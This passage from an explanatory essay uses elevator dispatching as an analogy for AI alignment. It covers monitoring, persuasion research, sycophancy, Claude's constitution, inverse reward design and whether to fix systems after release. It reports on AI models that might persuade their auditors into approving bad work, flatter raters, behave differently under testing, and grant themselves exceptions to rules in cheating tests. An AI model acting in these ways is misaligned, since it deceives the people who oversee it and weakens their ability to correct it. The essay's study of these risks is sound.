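Developers can also watch what models do in real use, as elevator companies log hall calls. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people try to provoke bad behavior. Monitoring commonly relies on a second AI model that reads the agent's actions and written reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that some are weakening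 faster than they had expected. An elevator log can also be incomplete, for example when it omits a refused passenger's earlier attempts, but an agent, unlike an elevator, itself writes the reasoning that its monitor reads.

### Feedback that the system can influence

A language model can argue with the people who rate it, whereas an elevator dispatcher can't persuade passengers that their wait was short. Some models are better at arguing than almost anyone.

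In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. Debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about another topic did, and AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could give away part of a £1 bonus. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and an AI model raised it by 21.3 pence.

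The advantage seems to come from volume. The models wrote replies more than five times as long as the debaters' and sent them almost instantly. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across the conditions, the number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a system with the wrong objectives could use persuasion on the people who audit it.

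Persuasion was much weaker in ordinary use. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 people use it. For some of them, it argued covertly against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. After eight weeks, the covert arguments had moved support for a specific proposal by about one percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. A single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The covert version failed largely because it had few chances to bring up the subject. Even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to discuss economics, 40% of its users never saw the subject mentioned.

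This may offer only limited reassurance to someone who supervises an AI system, because the open conversation is probably the closer comparison. The chatbot had to wait for an opening, but an agent explaining its work to a reviewer already has one, since the reviewer has asked about that work. Neither study tested whether a model could talk reviewers into approving bad work, though, and an experienced reviewer who can see the results may be harder to persuade than a volunteer discussing a policy.

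Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as tailoring answers to the quirks of their human evaluators instead of improving the answers. Training on approval is enough to produce this behavior, even if the model doesn't plan it, because the training reinforces whatever evaluators approve.

The persuasion experiments suggest some precautions. Reviewers could insist on short reports, check the work itself before reading the agent's account of it, and rate the work again later. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, the models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so a rating collected at the end of a conversation captures the effect near its peak. But a company that has to decide this week whether to keep an update can't easily wait several months.

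### Rules, reasons and intentions

Elevator engineers usually knew why they had chosen a formula, but they gave the controller only the formula. Otis's 1993 formula penalized quick arrivals, which was meant to free the car for other passengers. With some weights, it would keep a passenger waiting even in an otherwise empty building. A system that could use the reason for the penalty would have sent the car, because nobody else needed it.

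Language models can read explanations, and Anthropic now relies on this. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's 2023 constitution for its Claude models was a list of principles from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Its replacement, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), covers Anthropic's general-access models and mostly explains what they should consider and why. Anthropic wants Claude to understand a situation so well that it "could construct any rules we might come up with itself", and to act sensibly where those rules would fail.

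Gerstenmeyer and Peters had to argue for an exception to the elevator rule against carrying passengers the wrong way, because the rule sometimes forced a destination controller to refuse a call. A system with a good understanding of the reason for the rule might have found the exception itself.

However, explained reasons are harder to check. An owner can see from a log whether anyone waited more than 90 seconds, but two careful people may disagree about whether a model used good judgement. A system that weighs reasons can also find reasons to break a rule. The Decoder reports that in AISI's cheating tests, Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions that it treated as acceptable. This is only weak evidence against the constitution, because the tests did not compare models trained with and without it.

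Anthropic has kept some hard constraints, including a ban on serious help with biological weapons. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) lists the company's other priorities in order: safety, ethics, the company's guidelines and helpfulness. As with an elevator's goals, a ranking alone doesn't specify how much helpfulness to give up for a slight gain in safety, so the explanations have to provide that guidance.

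Training with the constitution still involves scoring. Azar reports that Anthropic uses the constitution to create training examples and to rank possible answers. If the rankings are based on a misreading of the text, the model learns from that misreading, so the objective can be bad even when the text's explanation is good.

An older idea applies to systems that receive nothing but a formula. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed that a robot should treat its stated reward as evidence about what its designers want. The evidence is good for the situations they had in mind when they wrote it and poor for others. In symbols,

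P(goal | formula) ∝ P(formula | goal) × P(goal)

The left side is the probability that the designers have a particular goal, given the formula they wrote. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P(goal) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, and P(formula | goal) is how likely designers with that goal would be to write this formula. This probability is high if following the formula would serve the goal well in the situations the designers had in mind.

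On Pan and colleagues' highway, the designers might have rewarded average speed because they wanted fast traffic or because they wanted short trips. Suppose the controller gives each goal a probability of 50%, and blocking the ramp gains 10 points if the goal is fast traffic but loses 100 if it is short trips. The expected score for blocking is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45, so the controller lets the cars merge. It would block the ramp only if the probability that the goal is fast traffic were above about 91%.

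Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a similar example, in which designers rewarded a robot for crossing certain kinds of ground without considering that it might meet lava. The robot avoided the lava because the reward formula gave no reliable information about it. But the method works only if the true goal is among those the robot considers. If "short trips" isn't among the highway controller's possible goals, the controller can't allow for the chance that it is the true one.

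Later researchers sought more evidence from designers. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), Ratner and colleagues let designers write a separate formula for each situation, then inferred a common goal from the set. An elevator engineer could write one formula for the morning rush and another for lunchtime. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Mindermann and colleagues had the system ask designers to choose between formulas, selecting the questions whose answers would be most informative. Liu and colleagues' 2026 method also assumes that a stated objective is only partial information, so it prepares a controller for the worst goal that fits its proxy.

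An explanation is also evidence of which goal was intended. "Maximize average speed" fits both goals on the highway, but adding "so that people get home sooner" rules one out. The constitution's reasons can help in this way even in unforeseen situations.

### Repair after release

Some people hold that objectives become good only through use, and the elevator record gives them a lot of support. Otis's engineers had been revising their scoring for more than a decade when customers' complaints led them to penalise the longest wait. Surtrac's developers had to watch their traffic signals for a year before they changed how pedestrians were served. OpenAI similarly argues that real-world use helps it "spot problems and understand what matters most to users". For example, it had not fully recognised how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and longer testing with the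 wrong questions might not have revealed this.

Developers can also repair a chatbot faster than an elevator system. OpenAI restored the old version of GPT-4o for everyone in about a day, while an elevator company may have to update its controllers building by building. Most of the incidents that users report are minor, so a developer that held back every system until it had found every fault would forgo large benefits to prevent small losses.

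Opponents reply that mistakes in elevator dispatching are unusually safe to learn from. Separate brakes and door locks protect passengers whatever the dispatcher does, so a bad objective only wastes their time. Agents have no equally dependable protection, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. When harm is permanent, what developers learn from it can only help other people. If each release of a system has a 1% chance of causing permanent harm, the chance that at least one of ten releases will cause it is almost 10%, however quickly the developer fixes the fault afterwards.

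They can also point out that a fault gets repaired only if somebody notices it. A model that pleases its raters draws fewer complaints, and one that behaves differently in tests makes the results misleading. A sudden change in behavior as systems grow, like the one on the simulated highway, would leave less time to react. Releasing a system to a few people first limits the damage only if the trial can reveal the fault, and in OpenAI's small trial of the GPT-4o update, the fault looked like an improvement.

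The disagreement is partly about which kind of fault is more common, and the evidence on that is poor. But developers can change some of the conditions. A backup of the shared storage in Gray Swan's scenario would have made the deleted file recoverable, and the other team could have complained in the usual way. For faults that distort the feedback, a developer needs a measure that the system was not trained on and cannot influence. The OpenAI testers who thought the model felt slightly off provided something close to this.
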